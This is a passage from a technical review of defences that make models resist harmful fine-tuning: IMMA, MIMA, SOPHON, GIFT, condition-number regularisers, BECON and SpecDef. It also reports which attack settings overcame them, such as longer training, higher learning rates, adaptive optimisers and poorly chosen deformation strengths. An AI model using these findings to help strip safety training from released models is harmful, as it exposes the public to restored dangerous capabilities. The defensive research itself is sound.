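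| Bounded inputs and well-behaved components | The linear-cost limit | Largely holds: word representations are bounded, though the behaviour of attention layers depends on their weights |

The LoRA loss is not strongly convex, because LoRA trains two matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses only their product. Multiplying $B$ by any positive number and dividing $A$ by the same number leaves the product unchanged, and so the loss too. Every best solution with a non-zero product is therefore on a curve of equally good solutions, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one best solution. The loss is flat along this curve, so at each of these solutions the Hessian's smallest singular value is zero and its condition number is infinite.

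This is true of an ordinary, unimmunised chatbot, yet Qi and colleagues removed such models' refusals with ten examples. Nguyen and colleagues leave out the zeros in their estimate and use the smallest non-zero singular value, but the convergence theorems do not cover that version for a non-convex loss.

The assumptions behind the linear-cost limit are closer to real language models than those behind any of the guarantees that fine-tuning will be slow. The theory therefore gives stronger evidence that one family of defences is limited than that any defence will hold. The only way to find out how long a defence delays an attacker on a particular language model is to run fine-tuning attacks on that model.

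## Experiments on image models

Researchers were attacking immunised image models before anyone had a theory of how immunisation might work. Zheng and Yeh released their method, IMMA, in 2023 and published it in 2024, a year before the condition-number framework appeared. IMMA is now mainly of historical interest because its successors outperform it in tests run by their own developers. Most of them still use its central idea of simulating the attack in advance.

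### IMMA

IMMA is a defence for text-to-image diffusion models. In training, such a model receives a description and a picture mixed with random noise, and predicts the noise. The loss $L$ is the squared error of this prediction. An attacker fine-tunes the model to lower $L$ on pictures of a forbidden concept, such as an artist's style, until the model can produce that concept.

Zheng and Yeh look for weights from which this training goes badly. They write the search as one optimisation problem inside another:

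$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_I, c;\, \theta, \phi^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^\star = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L(x_A, c;\, \theta, \phi)$$

Here $c$ is the forbidden concept, $\theta$ stands for the weights that the defender will release, and $\phi$ for the values that the attacker trains. The inner problem is the attack, on a batch of pictures $x_A$. The outer problem is the defence, which adjusts $\theta$ so that the loss on a separate batch $x_I$ stays high even after the attack. The algorithm repeats four steps:

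1. Draw two batches of pictures of the forbidden concept.
2. Act as the attacker, and take one gradient step that lowers the loss on one batch.
3. If the attack changes the model's own weights, copy those changes into the model.
4. Act as the defender, and take one gradient step that raises the loss on the other batch. This step changes only the cross-attention layers, where the model combines the text with the image.

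One gradient step approximates a whole attack poorly, so each round continues from the attacker's values in the previous round. When Zheng and Yeh removed this carry-over, or the copying in step 3, the attack succeeded. When they left out the simulated attack and only raised the loss, the model also became bad at learning other concepts. Immunising a model against LoRA with the full procedure took six minutes on one graphics card.

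They tested LoRA and two other kinds of attack. Textual Inversion leaves the model's weights alone and learns only the numerical representation of a new word, which then stands for the new object. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model's weights on a few photographs paired with a special word. To measure success, they compared the attacked model's pictures with reference pictures of the concept. If $s$ is the similarity between them, the gap ratio is

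$$\frac{s_{\text{without IMMA}} - s_{\text{with IMMA}}}{s_{\text{without IMMA}}}$$

A ratio of zero means that immunisation made no difference. The ratio depends heavily on the similarity measure. For eight artists' styles that an earlier method had erased and LoRA then restored, the paper's ratios average about 24% on two measures and 6% on the third. All 30 participants in a user study nevertheless judged the unprotected model's pictures closer to the originals.

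The results for erased objects are easier to interpret, because an image classifier can check whether the object is there. Across ten objects, the classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures before the attack. LoRA fine-tuning raised this to 45.5% on the unprotected model but only to 2.2% on the immunised one. However, immunisation also made the model much worse at generating the other nine objects. Their recognition rate fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and from 63.8% to 25.5% when the model was immunised against garbage trucks.

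IMMA had a smaller effect on nudity. After a LoRA attack on a model from which nudity had been erased, a detector found 60% less nudity than in the original model's pictures without IMMA, and 80% less with it. Even without immunisation, then, the attack fell far short of restoring nudity to its original level.

In the tests with new objects, protection was weaker against attacks that changed more of the model. On one similarity measure, the average gap ratio was 37% for Textual Inversion, 28% for DreamBooth with LoRA and 12% for ordinary DreamBooth. Three averages do not establish a trend, but full fine-tuning may be harder to stop than attacks that change less of the model.

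IMMA also requires the defender to choose which attack to simulate. Immunisation against DreamBooth appeared to work against Textual Inversion too, and vice versa, but the evidence is a set of example pictures.

### Several concepts at once

*Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (Zheng and Yeh, 2024) found that a model immunised with IMMA against Van Gogh's style could still relearn Monet's and Picasso's. The paper extends IMMA with a method called MIMA, which simulates a separate attack for each concept, each starting from a copy of the same weights. MIMA merges the attacked copies into one model, then changes the original weights so that the merged model does badly on every concept.

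MIMA merges most weights by averaging them. For the matrices that feed the text into the cross-attention layers, it solves a constrained least-squares problem instead. The solution reproduces each attacked copy's output on that copy's concept and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model on a set of harmless concepts. Because this solution has an explicit formula, the algorithm can calculate how a change in the original weights would affect the merged model.

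In tests on three groups of three erased objects, LoRA fine-tuning restored the objects in 39.0% of pictures without immunisation and 1.4% with MIMA. With two simpler extensions of IMMA, the figures were 15.6% and 17.6%. MIMA reduced recognition of other objects from 81.7% to 77.1%. This loss was much smaller than with IMMA, but the two studies used different erasure methods, so their results are not directly comparable.

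A defender can use MIMA without knowing the attack in advance. Zheng and Yeh tested the same immunised weights against four fine-tuning methods that teach a model new objects, and found positive average gaps for every group of concepts. They measured these gaps after 40 training steps, which is a short attack.

### SOPHON and the patient attacker

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding standard for both image classifiers and diffusion models: fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task should take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch, so that an attacker gains nothing from the pre-trained one.

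Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of training. The first simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on restricted data, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes. It measures the error after each step and changes the released weights to increase the total error. The second is ordinary training on the original task, which keeps the model useful.

Raising the error by maximising the usual classifier loss was unstable. If the model gives the correct class a probability $p$, this loss is $-\log p$. It has no upper limit, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw outputs grows as the prediction gets worse, so each step that raises the error makes the next one larger. Deng and colleagues instead minimise $-\log(1-p)$, which also pushes $p$ towards zero, but with a gradient that shrinks as $p$ falls.

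Another version of the loss trains the model to give every class the same probability. It needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on the restricted images. The version with labels targets a single task, so in principle a defender could stop a model from learning to infer race from photographs of faces without blocking other uses of the same photographs. The linear theory does not capture this distinction because its Hessian does not depend on the targets.

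In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained a classifier on ten easy ImageNet classes and restricted its use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten other classes. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. The table shows accuracy after 20 epochs (passes through the data).

| What the attacker trains | Unprotected model | Protected model |
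|---|---|---|
| All weights | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| All weights, starting with a new final layer | 85.1% | 13.3% |
| Only a new final layer (linear probing) | 44.5% | 10.4% |

Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. Protection held across five restricted datasets and five network designs. A protected diffusion model still had a loss of 0.705 on pictures of faces after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

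These attacks used gradient descent with momentum. Adaptive optimisers did better, and accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30. The protected model then reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta. Both results are more than ten percentage points above training from scratch, but took about ten times the effort. By the paper's standard, they are a partial success for the attacker.

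The defence's training simulated attacks with Adam, but these lasted only 50 steps, while the extended attack lasted about 12,500. A defender cannot simulate an attack of that length in every round of training. Deng and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of attacks with LoRA, and the defence withstood them.

### GIFT

IMMA's damage to harmless concepts was the starting point for Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*. GIFT does not simulate an attack. It alternates between training the image-generating network on harmless pictures and changing the cross-attention layers to make the model worse at the forbidden concept:

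$$L_{\text{immunise}} = L_{\text{max}} + \beta L_{\text{noise}}$$

The term $L_{\text{max}}$ is the negative of the usual loss, so minimising it makes the model's output worse. Abdalla and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the inner layers may still hold information about the concept that fine-tuning could recover. They therefore add the term $L_{\text{noise}}$, weighted by $\beta$, which pushes each layer's activations towards random noise with the same mean and variance. They took this technique, called representation noising, from work on language models.

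The GIFT experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and covered 26 objects, ten artistic styles and explicit images. On the objects, GIFT generally gave less protection than IMMA but more than no defence. However, a model immunised with GIFT was much easier to teach harmless objects than one immunised with IMMA. After fine-tuning on these objects, the GIFT model's images scored about as well as an unprotected model's, while the IMMA model's scored far lower.

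In the attack on Van Gogh's style, a model that had only had the style erased recovered it within 100 steps. A model protected with GIFT produced noise until about step 600. It then began to reproduce its training pictures, but it did not paint a cat in Van Gogh's style when asked to. Abdalla and colleagues regard this as a good compromise, because a model that can still learn something is more useful for harmless purposes. However, the protection might not stop an attacker who only wants copies of particular pictures.

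In tests of up to 2,500 steps on explicit images, models immunised with GIFT still produced noisy or failed pictures. A further 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt improved both the resistance and the quality of harmless pictures. Abdalla and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. They acknowledge that GIFT handles one concept at a time, needs a representative set of harmful pictures, and may damage harmless concepts that look similar to the forbidden one.

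Simulated attacks are still used. *Patronus* (2025) describes a defence for text-to-image models that, like SOPHON, fine-tunes the model on unsafe data with a mixture of strategies and trains it to perform badly afterwards.

### The condition-number experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested something different in 2025. Their question was whether a defender can push apart the condition numbers of a harmful task and a harmless one. They score the outcome with the relative immunisation ratio:

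$$\text{RIR} = \frac{\kappa(H_H(\theta_I))\,/\,\kappa(H_H(I))}{\kappa(H_P(\theta_I))\,/\,\kappa(H_P(I))}$$

The ratio's numerator is the factor by which immunisation multiplied the harmful task's condition number, and its denominator is the corresponding factor for the pre-training task. For deep networks, both factors are measured relative to the model before immunisation instead of the raw inputs. Successful immunisation gives a ratio far above 1.

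Two experiments used linear models, as the theory requires. The first used data on house sales, with 79 features, rather than images. The "harmful" task was to predict sale prices in one planning zone, and the harmless task was to predict plot sizes in the others. The second used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues turned the ten digits into ten classification tasks and tried all 90 ordered pairs of a harmful and a harmless task.

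The experiments on deep networks used ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and ViT, a larger vision transformer. Both had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. One harmful task was to recognise 196 models of car, using the Stanford Cars dataset. The other was to identify which of 211 countries or territories a photograph was taken in, using the Country211 dataset.

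| Experiment | Harmful $\kappa$ multiplied by | Pre-training $\kappa$ multiplied by | RIR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, linear | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356 | – |
| MNIST, linear | 6.3 | 0.149 | 70 | – |
| ResNet18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

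All the figures are averages over several runs, so the ratio is not exactly one column divided by the other.

The ratios overstate the protection, because only the harmful condition number affects how long an attacker needs. On house prices the ratio was 356, but the harmful condition number rose by a factor of 19. The rest of the ratio comes from making the harmless task easier. A simpler method in the same experiment, which directly optimises the difference between the two condition numbers, had a ratio of 93 but raised the harmful condition number by only about half.

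On the deep networks, the harmful condition number rose by a factor of 2.4 to 21. If fine-tuning slowed in proportion, an attacker who needed 100 steps would need 240 to 2,100. The slowdown may be smaller, because a large condition number alone does not make training slow.

Zheng and colleagues checked the speed of training directly in two cases. On house prices, they ran gradient descent with the best possible step size at every step. The final layer approached its optimum more slowly than on the raw data for the harmful task, and faster for the harmless one. On Stanford Cars, test accuracy under linear probing rose most slowly with their method for both deep networks. The theory predicts this slowdown, but the slowdown doesn't show that the model failed to learn the harmful task.

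The new regularisers outperformed the other methods. On MNIST, they succeeded for all 90 pairs of digits, while direct optimisation of the condition numbers failed for 32 and IMMA succeeded for only one. On the deep networks, IMMA's ratio was 0.97 on ResNet18 for both datasets, and 0.70 and 0.85 on ViT. A ratio below 1 means that, by this measure, IMMA made the harmful task relatively easier.

That result provides little evidence about how IMMA performs in its original use, because Zheng and colleagues had to rewrite it for classifiers and linear probing, and then scored it on a quantity it was not designed to change.

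### Limits of the deep-network results

The most serious limit is that Zheng and colleagues tested only linear probing. In Deng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, linear probing was by far the weakest attack on an unprotected model, about 40 points behind full fine-tuning and worse than training from scratch. It does better in other settings, but people use other attacks on language models, which Zheng and colleagues did not test.

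Immunisation also changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the final transformer block of ViT, so the earlier layers kept their original weights. An attacker could remove the altered blocks and train a classifier on the features from the earlier layers, with some loss of quality. The experiments do not include this attack.

The condition numbers are rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed them on 20 random groups of 100 pictures each and averaged the results. ResNet18 describes each picture with 512 features and ViT with 768, but 100 pictures can span at most 100 directions. Their definition of the condition number leaves out singular values of zero, so each estimate ignores most of the directions in which an attacker's final layer could move. They also used the ratio, along with test accuracy, to decide when to stop immunising the model, so the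 reported ratios are probably somewhat too favourable.

The changes in ImageNet accuracy are hard to attribute to immunisation. Every method compared, including IMMA, lowered accuracy on ResNet18, while nearly every method raised it slightly on ViT. The extra training may therefore explain part of both effects, and the gain on ViT is not evidence that immunisation improves a model.

Finally, recognising cars is a harmless stand-in for a harmful task. That is reasonable for a first test of whether two condition numbers can move apart, but it leaves open whether the data for a real harmful task differ enough from harmless data for this to happen.

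### The evidence under the four conditions

Stability has improved since IMMA, whose loss of around 21 points on unrelated objects would rule it out for most developers. MIMA, SOPHON and the condition-number method caused either no loss or a loss of between three and six points. These tests covered only ten object classes or a single benchmark, and a general-purpose model has many more abilities that immunisation could damage.

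Few experiments test whether an immunised model can still learn a harmless task it has not seen. The best evidence is for GIFT, because Abdalla and colleagues taught immunised models new harmless objects and compared the results with those of an unprotected model. Zheng and Yeh ran a similar test for IMMA, but reported only that immunisation impaired the learning of harmless objects less than that of forbidden ones. Zheng and colleagues measured the condition number of the pre-training task, which the model had already learned. Keeping the model trainable on new harmless tasks was not a goal of SOPHON.

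In the work on IMMA, SOPHON and GIFT, the attacker's pictures were different from the defender's but showed the same concept or came from the same dataset. This is the easier form of generalisation in the scheme of Rosati and colleagues. The harder form, where the kind of harm changes, has been tested directly only once, and immunising a model against learning Van Gogh's style did not stop it from learning Monet's. That result is unsurprising, but it matters because all of these defences start from a collection of examples, and a developer who wants to prevent harm in general cannot list every example in advance.

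The experiments support only the claim that immunisation delays harmful fine-tuning. IMMA, MIMA and GIFT all resisted small attacks that used at most a few dozen images. SOPHON was tested against the widest range of optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes, and longer runs with adaptive optimisers largely overcame it. The other defences might or might not have failed under the same conditions. They were mostly tested with standard attack settings, and people who build a defence have little reason to keep attacking it after it has held. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) has since tested immunised models against further attacks and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

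## Methods tested on both image and language models

Zheng and colleagues developed the condition-number method on linear models and image classifiers. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published what appears to be its first test on a language model, alongside BECON, the defence they propose instead. They adapted the method to Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, and it gave no protection.

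### The condition-number method on Llama-2-7B

The test simulates fine-tuning as a service. The provider first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A customer then uploads 1,000 examples, of which 200 are harmful questions with compliant answers and 800 come from a legitimate task. Nguyen and colleagues use three such tasks: SST2 (deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative), AGNEWS (sorting news articles into four topics) and GSM8K (solving school maths problems). After the provider fine-tunes the model on the customer's file for 20 epochs with LoRA, Nguyen and colleagues measure its harmful score on 699 malicious questions.

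The harmful examples come from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers that people have labelled by type of harm. In the versions that earlier studies used, some examples appeared in more than one of the defence, attack and evaluation sets. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built three sets that do not overlap.

The table shows the harmful score after the attack, in per cent. With ordinary safety training, the score before the attack was 0.81.

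| How the provider prepared the model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 |
| Adapted condition-number method | 38.57 | 38.01 | 27.75 |
| BECON | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 |

The adapted method did two to four points worse than ordinary safety training on all three tasks. These differences could be chance, since the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs for this method, but there is no sign of a benefit. Accuracy on the legitimate tasks was about the same with both methods.

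The reason the method failed is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the adapted model's condition number, so the method may not have raised it. If it did, and harmful training slowed by the same factor as the condition number rose in the image networks (2.4 to 21), the slowdown would probably have been visible. The attack left the ordinary model with a harmful score of 24% to 36%, while stronger attacks in the same paper raised scores to about 55%, so slowing the attack could still have lowered the score.

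The method may also have changed the wrong curvature. The original version acts on the Hessian of a linear probe, which depends only on the features that the frozen network passes to its final layer. The adapted version still works with a matrix of features, but the attacker used LoRA, which trains the inner layers and so changes the features themselves. There is no particular reason to expect LoRA to be slow just because the probe has a large condition number.

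Finally, BECON's developers were testing a competitor to their own method. They had more reason to tune BECON carefully than to tune the adapted image method, and the paper does not explain how they chose its settings. One failed adaptation is decent evidence that the image method does not carry over to language models without further work. It is weak evidence that condition numbers are irrelevant to language models, and some of BECON's own results suggest that they are relevant.

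### How BECON works

BECON is based on the lower bound of Nguyen and colleagues, which guarantees slow harmful training only if the condition number is large and the harmful gradients are small. The method has one term for each requirement and a third that keeps the model refusing.

The plateau term measures how much an attacker would gain from a single step. Let $L_H$ be the loss on harmful examples with compliant answers. BECON takes a step of fixed length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

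$$\theta_{\text{pert}} = \theta - \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_H(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|}$$

For a small $\rho$, the harmful loss falls by about $\rho\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|$, so penalising the fall penalises large gradients of that loss. If the harmful loss is 2.0 before the step and 1.7 after it, the penalty is about 0.3, and training moves the weights towards values where the same step would reduce the harmful loss by less.

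Some harmful examples respond to the step much more than others, so BECON weights them. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the term is

$$L_{\text{plateau}} = \sum_i w_i\,\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})\big), \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{|\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{pert}})|}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour sensitive examples. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.5$, so an example whose loss changes by 0.5 more than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

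The condition-number terms use the low-compute curvature estimate from the theory, with a batch of 16 harmful examples split into four groups of four. If the squared lengths of the groups' average gradients $g_k$ are 9, 4, 2 and 1, the estimated condition number is at least 9, provided that no group's gradient is a linear combination of the others. Increasing the largest squared length to 12 and reducing the smallest to 0.5 raises this lower bound to 24.

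To change the length of a gradient, BECON needs the gradient of that length, which involves the Hessian $H$. It avoids computing $H$ by comparing the group's gradient at two nearby points:

$$\nabla \|g\|^2 = 2Hg \approx \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta - \varepsilon g)\big)$$

It does this only for the longest and shortest gradients, which takes two extra backward passes per training step. The full loss is

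$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \|g_k\|^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \|g_k\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with refusals. In the main experiments $\lambda_1$ is 5 and the other two weights are 0.1. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient that makes the model better at refusing.
2. Compute the harmful gradient, take the trial step, and compute the harmful gradient again at the new point. The difference between the two gives the plateau term's gradient.
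3. Split the harmful batch into groups and find the longest and shortest group gradients.
4. Estimate how to lengthen the longest and shorten the shortest.
5. Add up the four directions with their weights and update the model.

The defender trains a LoRA adapter and merges it into the model's weights before release, so an attacker cannot remove the defence by deleting the adapter. Immunising Llama-2-7B this way took 5.7 hours and about 60 GB of graphics memory, while the adapted condition-number method took 1.5 hours and about 80 GB.

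### Results against poisoned customer data

BECON lowered the harmful score for every model and task that Nguyen and colleagues tested in the service setting. The table gives scores after ordinary safety training and after BECON for three further models, one from Google (Gemma) and two from Alibaba (Qwen).

| Model | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.77 → 16.21 | 39.91 → 4.24 | 32.05 → 8.15 |
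| Qwen2-7B | 33.86 → 3.34 | 31.00 → 2.91 | 14.54 → 2.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.45 → 2.67 | 15.35 → 1.33 | 7.77 → 4.77 |

Accuracy on the customers' legitimate tasks did not fall much. After fine-tuning, it was usually at least as high as with ordinary safety training. On Llama-2-7B, for instance, accuracy on the maths problems was 15.43% with BECON and 10.90% without.

BECON's advantage over ordinary safety training grows with the share of harmful data. With maths data containing no harmful examples, both scored about 2%. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, BECON scored 7.06% and ordinary safety training 27.85%. Booster, an earlier defence that also discourages the loss on harmful data from falling after a small step, did slightly better than BECON when 5% or less of the data was harmful, and worse above that.

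Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the attacker's BeaverTails examples with 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues. When these made up a tenth of the customer's data, harmful scores on Llama-2-7B were between 2.5% and 3.0% with BECON, compared with 11% to 16% without it. This is useful evidence that BECON generalises to another dataset. But the evaluation questions still came from BeaverTails, and the new examples, like the old ones, train the model to comply with harmful requests, so the test does not cover a different kind of harm.

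### Which part of BECON does the work

Nguyen and colleagues tested the terms separately on Llama-2-7B. The harmful scores were:

| Terms added to ordinary safety training | SST2 | AGNEWS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 |
| Condition number only | 12.49 | 13.59 | 20.13 |
| Plateau only | 13.07 | 15.93 | 8.92 or 10.40 |
| Both | 11.16 | 13.59 | 3.72 |

The paper gives two different figures for the plateau term alone on GSM8K, without explaining the difference.

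The main text reports only the GSM8K column, where the combination clearly beats either part alone, which supports the theory that a defender needs both. On the other two tasks, either part alone does nearly as well as both, and on AGNEWS the plateau term adds nothing to the condition-number terms. On Qwen3-4B with GSM8K, the condition-number terms alone did better (3.05%) than full BECON (4.77%). Whether a defender needs both parts therefore seems to depend on the task and the model.

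On SST2, the adapted method of Zheng and colleagues ended with a harmful score of 38.57%, while BECON's condition-number terms alone ended with 12.49%. Both methods aim to raise a condition number, but the adapted method uses the features that reach the final layer, while BECON estimates curvature across all the LoRA parameters, which resemble the ones the attacker will train. If that difference explains the gap, the idea behind the image method does transfer to language models despite the failed adaptation, but only when a defender applies it to the right part of the network.

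Another explanation is that BECON's condition-number terms work for some other reason. One of them shrinks the shortest harmful gradient, which could slow an attacker whether or not the condition number changes. To check the intended mechanism, Nguyen and colleagues tracked the singular values while immunising Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The smallest singular value fell, the largest rose, and the condition number increased as planned. But they measured this for only one LoRA module in the model's last block, because the calculation takes a lot of computation. They also did not test whether models with larger condition numbers were harder to attack, so the link between curvature and safety in a large language model is still an inference.

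### BECON when the attacker has the weights

In the open-weight tests, Nguyen and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with LoRA, varying the length of training in one set of runs and the learning rate in another. The first table shows harmful scores by number of epochs, apparently all at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 50.50 | 52.50 |
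| Booster | 1.43 | 2.58 | 24.32 | 48.78 | 49.21 | 51.93 |

The second shows scores by learning rate, apparently all after five epochs.

| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $5\times10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BECON | 1.14 | 1.00 | 34.33 | 47.93 | 54.79 | 54.51 |
| Booster | 1.00 | 1.43 | 34.48 | 49.07 | 55.65 | 56.22 |

BECON almost completely withstands a short attack with a small learning rate. Training for four times as many epochs raises the harmful score from 1% to 27%, and using a learning rate five times as high raises it to 34% without lengthening the attack. An attacker who tried a few learning rates would find one that works within an afternoon.

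The tables do not include an unprotected model, so they do not show how long the delay is. BECON and Booster score almost the same. Booster scores lower in five of the six runs that vary in length, by at most 3.15 points, and BECON scores lower in five of the six that vary in learning rate, by at most 1.71 points. Booster has no equivalent of BECON's condition-number terms, so those terms seem to add little against this attacker, although they help in the service setting.

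Most of the open-weight results come from a single run with one random seed. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of the attacks with three seeds because an older defence, RepNoise, had beaten BECON in both. BECON's scores barely changed. RepNoise scored 15.74%, 44.35% and 36.91% after 20 epochs in the three runs, so its win in the main table was luck. The repeats are reassuring about BECON, but they also show that a single run is not enough to judge some defences.

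The test of full fine-tuning was much smaller. The attacker had 100 harmful examples, at most five epochs and a learning rate no higher than $10^{-5}$. With batches of 16, five epochs is about 35 training steps. The harmful score rose with every epoch, from 0.86% after the first to 5.87% after the fifth. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model remains robust when an attacker updates all its parameters. The test is too limited to support this conclusion, because they stopped while the score was still rising, ran no unprotected model for comparison, and did not try the higher learning rates that had defeated BECON under LoRA.

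The results for stability and trainability were better. The immunised model lost about half a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and between three and five points on two tests of everyday reasoning and science, but gained nearly four on a test of truthfulness. When fine-tuned on harmless data, it matched the original model on SST2, scored four points higher on AGNEWS and two points lower on GSM8K. These are familiar classification and maths tasks, so the results don't show how well the model would learn something more demanding.

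### BECON and relearning

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether BECON could stop a model from recovering knowledge it had unlearned. This is closer to the image experiments with erased concepts because the attacker wants to restore an ability, not just stop the model from refusing.

The language-model test of BECON used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Applying an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation to biosecurity material lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to 26%, about what guessing achieves with four options. After three epochs of fine-tuning on some of the removed material, accuracy was back to 51% without BECON's extra terms and still 26% with them. In a comparison by number of examples, fine-tuning on 60 examples raised accuracy to 63% without the terms and 36% with them.

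The difference is large, and the figures are averages over three runs. But the attack used only a few dozen examples, one learning rate and a few epochs. In the open-weight tests, BECON also looked nearly perfect until the attacker trained longer or raised the learning rate.

### How SpecDef makes fine-tuning break down

Rosati and colleagues tested their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), on the image generator Stable Diffusion and on two language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. SpecDef rewrites some of the model's weight matrices, without training, so that the model computes the same outputs but becomes extremely sensitive to changes in its weights.

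Any weight matrix can be split into $\theta = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. SpecDef then works like this:

1. Choose some layers, for example five at random.
2. In each, multiply the largest singular values by a big number $\alpha$. This turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$ and the matrix into $\theta' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$. Most experiments change the 25 largest.
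3. Directly after each changed layer, insert a new layer $\theta_{\text{comp}} = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$ that shrinks the same directions again.

The two layers multiply to $\theta_{\text{comp}}\theta' = U\Sigma V^\top = \theta$, so the outputs stay the same. The procedure needs no harmful examples and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Even when $\alpha$ was a billion, scores on standard language benchmarks changed by no more than about one point.

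A layer with a single weight shows why training then fails. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3. With $\alpha$ at one million, SpecDef replaces it with a layer that multiplies by 3,000,000 and another that multiplies by 0.000001. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step, regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the original weight would move from 3 to about 3.00001. In the deformed model, the second weight moves from 0.000001 to 0.000011 or −0.000009, so after one step the pair multiplies its input by about 33 or −27 instead of 3.

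To avoid this, the attacker needs a learning rate well below one millionth, at which the rest of the model hardly learns. Rosati and colleagues therefore suggest setting $\alpha$ to the reciprocal of the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns. Many language models stop learning below about $10^{-6}$, so $\alpha$ would be about one million, although smaller values were sometimes enough.

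By the same arithmetic, choosing $\alpha$ too small can help the attacker. With $\alpha$ at 1,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the pair's combined effect changes by about 0.003 per step, which is 3,000 times as much as in the original layer but still small relative to 3. The attacker gets the benefit of a much larger learning rate without the breakdown.

### What happened when Rosati and colleagues attacked SpecDef

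Rosati and colleagues ran two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. One tried to restore biosecurity knowledge that an unlearning method had removed, and the other fine-tuned the model on harmful answers from BeaverTails. They stopped each run when the attack's score passed 60% or the model diverged, meaning that its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) doubled. The table shows the average number of steps and final score over three runs at the lowest learning rate, $10^{-6}$.

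| $\alpha$ | Relearning biosecurity | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 120 steps, 62% | 293 steps, 62% |
| 1,000 | 176 steps, 42%, at least one run diverged | 33 steps, 67%, at least one run diverged |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 20%, all runs diverged | 13 steps, 62%, at least one run diverged |
| 1,000,000 | 10 steps, 22%, all runs diverged | 10 steps, 4%, all runs diverged |

An $\alpha$ of 2,500 was enough to make every relearning run diverge at all five learning rates, but only the largest $\alpha$ did this for harmful fine-tuning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, smaller values helped the attacker, who reached the harmful target in 33 steps instead of 293. A developer who chose $\alpha$ from the relearning results alone could therefore make harmful fine-tuning easier.

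GPT-OSS-20B behaved the same way under LoRA. Without a defence, the attack took 580 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, it took 16 steps. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run diverged at all three learning rates.

They also attacked Llama-3.1-8B with three optimisers that adjust to the shape of the loss, since these might work better under extreme curvature. Muon was the most successful. At some settings it made progress with $\alpha$ at 10,000, but all its runs diverged with $\alpha$ at 100,000.

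One test used a Stable Diffusion model from which an earlier method had erased nudity. A detector found 346 instances of nudity in the original model's pictures and 59 in the erased model's. After LoRA fine-tuning, the count was 311 on average without further protection, 128 with IMMA and zero with SpecDef. SpecDef also kept the model from relearning Van Gogh's style over 50 epochs.

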